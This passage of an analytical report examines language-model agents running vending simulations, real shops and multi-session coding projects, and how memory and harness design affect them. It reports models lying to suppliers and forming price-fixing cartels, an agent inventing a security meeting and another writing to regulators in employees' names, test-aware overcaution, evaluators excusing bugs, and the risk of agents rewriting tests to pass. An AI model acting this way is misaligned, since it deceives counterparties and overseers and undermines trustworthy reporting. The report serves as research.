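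As with Gemini's search for the Tea, the agent's own statements sustained its false belief. Each email about the closure stayed in the context window, so the agent reread it before writing the next one. Gemini's failed searches were compatible with its mistake, but the simulation contradicted this agent's belief every day, and the agent explained the contradiction away.

Other models reacted differently to the same misread delivery. In its worst run, o3-mini looked for someone who could resolve the problem, and later began describing its tool calls in text instead of making them. It was unable to use a tool for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its payment. It then sent legal threats every day, shortening the deadline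 from 30 days to one second.

Some agents recovered after giving up. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245 and spent hundreds of messages asking for something else to do. Around message 1,081, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the supplier had sent it after its failed attempt to stock the vending machine. It tried again and made some sales.

### Collapse and the full context window

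Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents collapse because their input has grown too long. They compared the average day each model's sales stopped with the average day its 30,000-token window filled up.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Window full (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 | +34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 | +14 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 | +15 |
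| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 | −86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 | +6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 | −24 |

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot by itself explain the collapses. If it could, performance should fall while the context window is filling, but Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled. Haiku stopped 24 days before its window filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

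The correlation is weak support for this, because its low value depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Among the other eight models, it is about 0.81. Even that higher figure would not show that full windows cause collapse, because a model that takes few actions a day fills its window later and also gets through more days before its 2,000 messages run out. Both dates would therefore tend to be later anyway.

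The comparison also cannot rule out forgetting as a cause. Once the window is full, each new message pushes out an old one, so an agent that collapses 51 days later may have lost something it needed. Records of individual runs are better evidence. In Sonnet's shortest run, the trouble began by message 190, probably well before the window was full, and the misread confirmation was only a few days old.

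In another experiment, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The model did worse with the larger windows, which is consistent with context rot. It used its memory tools about equally often at all three sizes, so it did not make up for a small window by taking more notes. Each size had five runs and the results varied a lot, so the experiment is weak evidence about other models.

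If an agent collapses without having forgotten anything, a larger context window or better notes would not have prevented it. The agent had the confirmation and the error message in its context and drew the wrong conclusion from them. Notes could still help with later orders, because after one false alarm the agent could record that goods may arrive in the afternoon and that it should check the storage before filling the machine. But it has to get through the first false alarm to write that note, which requires investigating the error before acting on it. A stronger model might do this without any change to its weights, so these early collapses are poor evidence that agents need continual learning to run a simple business.

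### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the simulation to a full year, which takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or switch the goods after agreeing to a deal, and even honest ones expect the agent to negotiate. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original version. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that the context limit is 69,000 tokens and that the harness automatically trims older text.

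The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year. Unsold stock doesn't count, so hoarding goods, as Sonnet did in its best run, no longer helps. According to the agent's instructions, Andon Labs will judge it only on this balance.

The highest score is Gemini 4 Carbon's average of $16,484, from November 2026, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The next table compares Gemini 4 Carbon with other models.

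| Model | Average balance after a year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Early collapses seem to have disappeared among the leading models. An agent that gave up at the start would use up its $500 in 250 days and end the year with nothing. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had ended that way, the standard error of its average would be at least a quarter of the average, or about $3,900, but Andon Labs gives a margin of $1,074. The same calculation rules out a run ending at zero for every other model in the September 2026 top ten. An agent could still have stopped late in the year with money left, but Andon Labs found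 that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year.

Weaker models still do badly, but an average does not show how they failed. Grok 4.3 may have abandoned the business or simply traded at a loss. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a later simulation with vending machines at several sites, says more generally that final results reveal little about why agents fail. Some failures in the new version of Vending-Bench are ordinary commercial mistakes. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much and once paid a company that turned out to have closed, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. The model also paid $2.40 for a can of soda.

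The simulation has no maximum score, so results can't be given as a percentage of good play. In their 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson said they would consider the benchmark saturated once models consistently exploited the simulation's rules, earned a lot and varied little between runs. GPT-6 Astra's margin is about 7% of its average and Opus 5's about 19%, so at least one of the leading models has become fairly consistent. But the leading score rose by about $822 a month up to September and has risen again since, which suggests that models can still earn more.

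Newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Fable 5.2 came twelfth. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the test and remembered from the paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. This knowledge did not make it run the business well, although knowledge of walkthroughs had helped Claude play Pokémon. Fable 5.2 suspected that failed suppliers were traps and that complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score, and the report also mentions poor memory.

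### Lies and price-fixing in profitable runs

Some of the most profitable models deceive the simulated companies they deal with. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This excludes honest memory errors, which are common. All three models lied to suppliers by this standard.

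In one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had been paying, cut them by about 21%, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts "for months". It had bought from that distributor for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a rival supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but not received. The rival matched the false price.

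GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned more than all three, so a high score does not require lying. Lying also did not make Opus 5.5 especially profitable. But GPT-6 Sol came close to Astra's score while lying to suppliers, keeping goods it had not paid for and selling stock it had promised to withdraw. Nobody has compared the same model with and without the deception, so it is unclear how much the lies added to earnings.

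Price-fixing appears mainly in the Arena, a version in which several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

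Notes can make such conduct last. When suppliers mistakenly sent Grok 4.7 the same shipment twice, it kept quiet about the extra goods and wrote a policy of doing so into its notes. Without a written policy, an agent might decide differently the next time. With one, it can reread the policy and repeat the choice months later, after the original reasoning has dropped out of its context window.

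## Real shops run by language-model agents

Vending-Bench simulates customers mostly with a formula that calculates sales from prices and weather. Real customers ask for favours, argue about prices and remember what the shop promised them. Anthropic and Andon Labs tested an agent with real customers in 2025 in Project Vend, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both open to the public.

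### The office shop and its notes

The shop began as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in spring 2025 under the nickname Claudius. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprints part of the instructions.

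Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It ordered goods by email from Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon Labs also sent people to restock the shop. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius also had tools for keeping notes on things like the current balance and projected cash flow.

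Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a refrigerator where staff could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Better notes would not have helped in either case, because Claudius already had the relevant facts. It also sold tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing any research.

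### Discounts that came back within days

Customers on Slack talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes, and others used the codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed with the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish the codes, but it was offering discounts again within days.

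Anthropic does not say whether Claudius wrote the decision in its notes, so it is unclear why Claudius went back on it. Claudius may not have recorded the decision, or may have recorded it and never reread it. It may also have read the note and still granted the next customer's request. Anthropic calls learning and memory substantial challenges in this phase, but it also suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests.

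### The meeting with security

On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee said no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

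Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius became alarmed and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it realised that the date was 1 April. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

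As with Gemini's search for the Tea, the agent produced a false statement and stored it. Here, though, the false entry may have helped, because it gave Claudius an account of the previous day in which it was an AI. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered. But an agent reading the note in a later session would believe that someone at Anthropic had tampered with it. The entry would also be hard to check, because nothing in the sales figures or the stock list would contradict it. The agent would have to ask the people who supposedly attended the meeting.

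### New tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the shop. Several additions in this phase kept records for the agent or gave it information when it had to make a decision.

| Addition | Use |
|---|---|
| Customer database | Tracks customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries |
| Purchase costs in the inventory system | Claudius always sees what it paid for an item |
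| Reminders | Claudius can set itself prompts for later tasks |
| Web browser | Claudius can check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites |
| Payment links | Customers can pay before Claudius orders |
| Seymour Cash, a manager agent | Sets targets and rules on financial requests |
| Clothius, a merchandise agent | Designs and orders T-shirts, hats and other custom goods |

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. The figures for the manager, Cash, are less encouraging. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, which implies more than 800 approvals.

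The fall in discounts therefore overstates the improvement. A full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on the same item. Anthropic doesn't give the totals needed to work out the net effect, and it suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash. Much of the leniency moved from discounts to refunds and credits, which suggests that Claudius's tendency to please customers was a major cause of the earlier relapse. If Claudius had only been forgetting its decision, a manager who enforced the rule should have been enough to fix the problem.

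Like Gemini and its critic, Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses. They sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Claudius listed 27 notes on their "ultimate journey" among its achievements. If it really wrote those notes, they would get in the way of later searches for useful information. Anthropic eventually stopped the nightly conversations with firmer prompts.

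### Procedures as institutional memory

Anthropic says that requiring Claudius to follow procedures was one of its most effective changes. In the first phase, when asked for a new product, Claudius immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, its prompt required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices and waiting times went up but became more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to the checklists of an ordinary company, which serve as a kind of institutional memory and keep employees from repeating common mistakes.

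A standing procedure avoids most of the ways an agent can lose a lesson. After Claudius sells a cube at a loss, a note to check the cost next time helps only if Claudius writes it, finds it and acts on it. If the instruction is already in the prompt, Claudius only has to act on it, which would raise the success rate in the earlier example of notes from 86% to 95%. Displaying purchase costs helps in a similar way, because Claudius doesn't have to remember to look for them.

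However, the lesson came from Anthropic's staff, who watched the first phase, identified the recurring mistake and wrote a rule against it. This supports Patel's view that the agent does not improve with practice. It also suggests that an agent with fixed weights can still follow a lesson once someone has put it in the right place. But each procedure takes up space in the context window, and engineers can only write procedures for mistakes they have seen or foreseen.

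It is unclear how much the procedures contributed, because other things changed over the same period. Anthropic changed the models, tools and prompts, and says there was no clean break between the phases. The goods also changed: Clothius sold merchandise at a decent profit, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made it easier to earn money on tungsten cubes. Customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals. Anthropic reports no trial of Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, or of Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, which would have shown how much the stronger model added. Checking costs plausibly led to better prices, since the link is so direct, but its share of the profit is unknown.

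### Customers who test the agent

Claudius remained easy to fool. An engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to agree. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans such contracts. When someone reported thefts from the refrigerator, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum.

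In a vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation had chosen "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. It then confused naming the manager with appointing one, and announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the new chief executive. Claudius needed to check a law, its own authority or the result of a vote before acting. None of these mistakes came from forgetting something it had learned earlier.

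Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the arrangements from both phases in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. That account does not distinguish between the two arrangements, so it is weak evidence about the second phase. But it adds to the suspicion that the office shop did better partly because its customers had stopped trying to exploit it.

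### A store with $100,000

Andon Labs decided that vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to its launch announcement, reprinted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It leased a store in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders mainly wanted to learn what the agent could and could not handle.

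Luna, which runs on Claude, chose the store's products and prices, commissioned a mural and hired two full-time workers. It manages them through Slack and monitors the store through security cameras. Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026), so Luna's staffing decisions go through people at the company.

In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the founders thought this unlikely but hoped that newer models would make a profit during the lease. By late April, the store had lost about $13,000, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At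 US Store* reports a bank balance of $61,186 five months after the March start.

This balance is a poor measure of Luna's skill. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, almost all of the $38,814 fall. If the rent came out of this account, sales would have had to cover all but about $1,300 of the wages, stock and other costs. But an SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found in September that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Andon Labs therefore probably pays some of the bills from elsewhere, and the store's true losses may be larger than the balance suggests.

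By the time of that visit, the balance had dropped to about $60,000. The reporter found no other customers and described the stock as a jumble of novelty gifts. A customer who wanted a soda had to order it from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk stood at the counter. The choice of goods seems more likely to explain the poor sales than anything Luna forgot. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the losses to limited memory and poor decisions, but nobody has measured how much either one cost, and no human-run store with the same lease and budget exists for comparison.

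### The lost handbook

Luna's most closely documented memory failure involved rules it had written itself. Luna produced an employee handbook after Andon Labs asked whether the store had any basic workplace rules. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

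Six days later, Luna hired a worker who then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. One Sunday, when working alone, the employee opened the store 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to a summary of The Decoder's report on the Japanese site TechFeed. When the employee wrote one day that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08.

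Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook, and Luna found it. The text was still stored outside the context window, but Luna had failed to retrieve it earlier. Luna then proposed a verbal warning, because its files contained no earlier formal step. An Andon Labs staff member replied that people had already held several formal conversations with the worker in person, and asked Luna to consider whether the job was right for the worker. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company carried it out. According to Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, conceded that the staff member's question had been leading.

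The missing handbook explains only part of the delay. Its rule counted only unexcused lateness, and Luna had repeatedly excused the worker, so it might have kept doing so even if it had seen the rule. A manager could also notice 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts without a handbook. Luna's leniency resembles Claudius's discounts, since both agents kept granting small concessions that people wanted. Poor records probably made this worse, because an agent that doesn't see the earlier late arrivals has to judge each new one as if it were the first.

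Accounts of the case disagree in places. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, writes that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, but Luna mentions no formal step on file in its own message. The in-person conversations may explain the difference, since Luna apparently had no record of them. Stan also says the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Andon Labs says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time. If Andon Labs is right, a model much newer than the one in the office shop still failed to look up its own rules.

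Luna's choice of a replacement was a different kind of failure. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna quickly recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and was possibly under-qualified. Luna had just dismissed someone for unreliability, so it was unlikely to have forgotten why punctuality mattered.

### Repeated mistakes at the store and the café

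Luna also forgot to arrange staff for the store's opening. IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* reports that Andon Labs considers poor memory one of the biggest causes of Luna's mistakes, because information sometimes drops out of its working context. Luna also scheduled too few people for busy weekends at first, which looks more like inexperience than poor memory, and corrected this after talking to the team.

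In photos of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asks Felix Carson, a clerk, to remove it, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Slashdot quotes. The first request came from misreading the image, but a note about the cover would prevent the later ones, so Luna either never recorded the correction or does not use it. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility about time off.

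By contrast, Luna made up an answer about tea in a telephone interview with NBC, explaining why it had chosen a particular brand for the store, which does not sell tea. Moneywise reports that Luna sent a correction within minutes of the call. It could evidently find out what the store sold, but it had answered without checking.

The Stockholm café opened on 18 April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which initially ran on Google's Gemini. Mona hires the staff and orders the supplies, while human baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* puts its sales in the first two weeks at 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that sales had passed $5,700 but that less than $5,000 of the original budget remained.

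Andon Labs says, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

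The agent made errors of judgment about the eggs and tomatoes; it had no direct experience of kitchens and did not ask about this one. Its repeated over-ordering is harder to classify. Business Today (2026) mentions 3,000 gloves and large amounts of toilet paper. One oversized order suggests that the agent misjudged how much the café would use, but if it buys the same goods again while the shelves are full, it may have lost track of the earlier order. A stock list that is always in view, like the one Claudius received in the second phase, would help an agent keep track of what it has bought but do little to improve its estimates of what the café will use.

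Mona also wrote to city regulators in the names of two employees, which better memory would not have prevented. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had switched Mona to GPT-5.5 by June, but that Mona still had little memory and had forgotten about an event it booked for 150 people. In September, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for other companies that want to run their businesses on Pion, the platform it uses to run its own.

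## Web applications built over many sessions through progress files

Luna's handbook was in storage, but nothing in Luna's harness made the agent look for it. For coding projects, Anthropic's engineers decided in advance which files an agent must keep and had every new session start by reading them. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), written by Justin Young, describes the method using a clone of claude.ai, the website where people chat with Claude. The project was too large for one context window. Young compares the agents to engineers working in shifts, who each arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

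A coding agent starts with an advantage over an agent that runs a shop, because its work stays on disk as code. But a new session can't tell from the code alone which planned features haven't been started, even if it can see that the app has a chat window and a sidebar.

With compaction alone, Claude failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build the whole app at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. The next session found half-written code that the previous one hadn't documented, and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Later in the project, a new session would see that a lot had been built and, with no record of the missing features, declare the job done.

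### Four records for the next session

In the first session, Claude gets a separate prompt with instructions to prepare the project for later sessions rather than build the app. Young calls this session the initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but they differ only in their opening prompt and share a system prompt, tools and harness.

The initializer writes a start-up script, init.sh, that launches the app on a local server. Later sessions run it instead of working out how to start the app.

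It also expands the user's request into a feature list. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 entries, all initially marked as failing with a "passes" field set to false. One entry covers the button that starts a new chat. Its steps are to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation opens, the welcome screen appears, and the conversation shows up in the sidebar.

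The third record is claude-progress.txt, a progress file in which the agent summarises what it did in each session. The fourth is the history kept by git, a program that saves successive versions of the code as commits, each with a short message. If a change breaks the app, the agent can use git to restore a version that worked. Git also stores the exact changes to the code, so the agent can check a doubtful entry in the progress file against them. Gemini had no comparable record to check its search for the Tea against.

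### Why the agent may change only one field

Young told the coding agents to change only the "passes" field in the feature list, and warned them strongly that removing or rewriting tests was unacceptable because it could lead to missing or faulty features. Without this rule, an agent that failed to make the sidebar update could delete that step and mark the feature as passing.

Small edits would also add up, as losses do over repeated summaries. If each of 200 sessions had a 1% chance of rewording or dropping a given entry, an average of about 27 out of 200 entries would keep their original wording.

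The list is in JSON, a format for structured data with labelled fields. Young's team chose it after trying Markdown, ordinary text with simple formatting marks, because the model was less likely to change or overwrite a JSON file inappropriately. Young doesn't explain why, but the agent may treat a Markdown checklist as prose it is free to improve and a JSON entry as data for a program.

The rule is only an instruction, and Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both of Anthropic, point out in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits. A harness could enforce the rule by rejecting changes to any field other than "passes". Even then, an agent could set "passes" to true for a feature that doesn't work, so the list's accuracy depends on honest testing.

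The rule also protects bad entries. Prabaker and Wilson say the initializer could list hundreds of features, forcing later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions.

### One session from the first command to the commit

At the start of a coding session, the agent confirms which folder it is in, since it may edit files only there. It then reads the progress file, the feature list and the messages of the last 20 commits, and runs init.sh to start the app.

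Before writing any code, the agent checks that the app still works. It uses Puppeteer, a tool for operating a web browser, to open a new chat, send a message and wait for a reply. If this fails, the agent fixes the fault before adding a feature, because building on broken code would probably make the problem worse.

The agent then picks the most important feature still marked as failing, such as the new-chat button, and works only on that. When the code is ready, the agent follows the listed steps in the browser as a user would. If they all succeed, it changes "passes" to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file. In the next session, the agent starts with an empty context window and reads the same files.

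According to the instructions for *autonomous coding*, a software package with the same two-agent pattern, each session after the first takes 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take between 17 and 50 hours.

The table shows which file or rule addresses each failure.

| Failure | File or rule that addresses it |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts everything at once | Each session works on one feature |
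| A later session declares the project finished | Every session reads the feature list, where unfinished features are still marked as failing |
| The agent marks a feature as done without testing it | The agent may change "passes" only after testing the feature in the browser |
| A session leaves the code broken or unexplained | Each session ends with a commit and a progress summary, and the next one begins with a basic test |
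| The agent wastes time working out how to run the app | init.sh starts it |

The untested features were more a problem of judgment than of memory. Claude tested its code without being told to, for example by sending requests directly to the server, but it sometimes failed to notice that a feature didn't work for a user. Young reports that the browser tools improved performance dramatically. However, Claude could not see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

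Young gives no figures for the improvement and doesn't report how many of the 200 features ended up working or how many times the team ran the project. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* credits the harness with production-quality web applications, which Young's account doesn't support. The account is better evidence about the failures, since the team observed them and built a specific remedy for each. Other developers had also arrived at part of the design, including Geoffrey Huntley, whose "Ralph Wiggum" technique from July 2025 repeatedly starts a coding agent in a fresh session and has it do one task from a plan.

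### Context anxiety

Starting each session with an empty context window also helped with context anxiety, an agent's tendency to finish early near its supposed context limit. This differs from forgetting because it results from the agent's estimate of how much room it has left, which can be wrong.

The habit is easy to confuse with the earlier failure in which a session declares the project finished. An agent with this habit rushes late in a long session, when its context window is filling up, whereas a fresh session declares the project finished because it sees a lot of completed work. A feature list helps with both because it shows how much is left to do.

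Prabaker and Wilson say that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had made resets necessary, had become more aware of how many tokens it had used and how close it was to the limit. This may be why it hurried, though they don't draw that connection.

Anthropic's staff disagree about when context anxiety went away. In the talk, Prabaker said that Opus 4.5 had it and that it disappeared with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's two written accounts, which are probably more reliable, say it disappeared one model earlier, with Opus 4.5. None of the three includes a measurement, though it would have been easy to count how often each model stopped with features unfinished. According to Young's post, Opus 4.5 still could not build a production-quality app with compaction alone, so the feature list was needed even after the habit disappeared.

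### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

The revised harness mainly addressed a different weakness, Claude's tendency to praise its own work even when a person could see that it was mediocre. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, therefore assigned planning, building and checking to three separate agents.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in those decisions would spread to everything built on them. This avoids some of the problems with the initializer's long list.

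The builder, which Rajasekaran calls the generator, works in sprints of one feature each. Before each sprint, it proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator objects if the plan or the tests are inadequate, and the two exchange files until they agree on what Rajasekaran calls a sprint contract. The contract serves the same purpose as an entry in the feature list, but the agents write it shortly before the work, when they know what the rest of the app looks like.

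After the sprint, the evaluator uses the running app in a browser and tests the server and the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below the threshold, the sprint fails and the builder receives a list of faults.

The evaluator doesn't see the builder's reasoning. Prabaker's team tried sharing it and found that a structured handoff worked better, because the reasoning can also pass on the builder's mistaken confidence. Gemini's critic, by contrast, read the same context as the player.

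Prabaker also recommends a work log that records each attempt, the bug the evaluator found, the fix and whether the fix worked. A later session can then avoid an approach that has already failed.

### The game maker

Rajasekaran compared the full harness with a single agent. Both used Opus 4.5 and received the same one-sentence request for a program that lets people design and play simple 2D games.

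| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | The one-sentence request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Playing a game | The characters appear but do not respond to the keys | The player can move and jump, with some faults |

The single agent's program looked plausible until Rajasekaran tried to play a game. The code defining the characters was not properly connected to the code running the game, and nothing on the screen showed this. The full harness produced a playable game, but the character sank into a platform after jumping on it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way.

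The full harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent, so the comparison doesn't show that three agents are a better use of money than one. For $200, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or had it spend hours testing and repairing its first attempt. In the mathematics experiments with LEGO-Prover, the apparent benefit of a skill library largely disappeared when both methods had the same budget. The comparison also included only one run of each set-up, and the person who designed the harness judged the results. Prabaker calls the run an expensive experiment and doesn't recommend it as the usual way to build an app.

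The evaluator's bug reports are more convincing than the overall result because they describe real defects that it found by using the program. One contract had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator found that the rectangle-fill tool placed tiles only at the start and end of a drag, and that the server rejected requests to reorder animation frames because it read the word "reorder" as a frame number. According to Prabaker, the code had passed its own unit tests despite this second bug.

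The comparison provides little evidence about memory. The single agent worked for only 20 minutes, and the builder in the full harness ran as one continuous session with compaction. The game failed because nobody had tried to play it, so a better progress file would probably not have helped.

### An evaluator that excuses the bugs it finds

At first, Claude was a poor evaluator too. Rajasekaran watched it find real problems, reason that they were minor, and approve the work. It also tested only the obvious uses of a feature. Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgments that differed from his own, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. This took several rounds, and the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not tested thoroughly.

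Separating the evaluator from the builder therefore did not remove the leniency, just as giving Claudius a manager did not stop the generosity at the office shop. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator strict than to make a builder critical of its own work. As at the shop, the correction came from a person rather than the agents.

Earlier tests on web page design suggest another limit, which is that a page's score can improve while the page gets worse in a person's eyes. The evaluator's scores generally rose over 5 to 15 rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle rounds to the last one.

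### What Opus 4.6 no longer needed

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran was already trying to make the harness cheaper. He had first cut many parts at once, but the results got worse and he could not tell which part had mattered, so he then removed one part at a time.

| | November 2025 harness | Revised harness, Opus 4.5 | Revised harness, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |
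| Division of work | One feature per session | One feature per sprint | One continuous build |
| Testing | The coding agent tests its own feature | The evaluator tests after each sprint | The evaluator tests after the whole build |

Rajasekaran kept both the planner and the evaluator. Without the planner, the builder started coding immediately and made an app with fewer features. Rajasekaran found the evaluator worth its cost only for work at the limit of what the model could do alone.

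He tested the simpler harness by asking for a browser-based music production program. The first build ran for 2 hours and 7 minutes without being divided into sprints. The whole run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70, including $10.39 for the evaluator's three rounds of testing. Repairs in the second and third builds cost another $42.77, so testing and repairs made up about 43% of the total.

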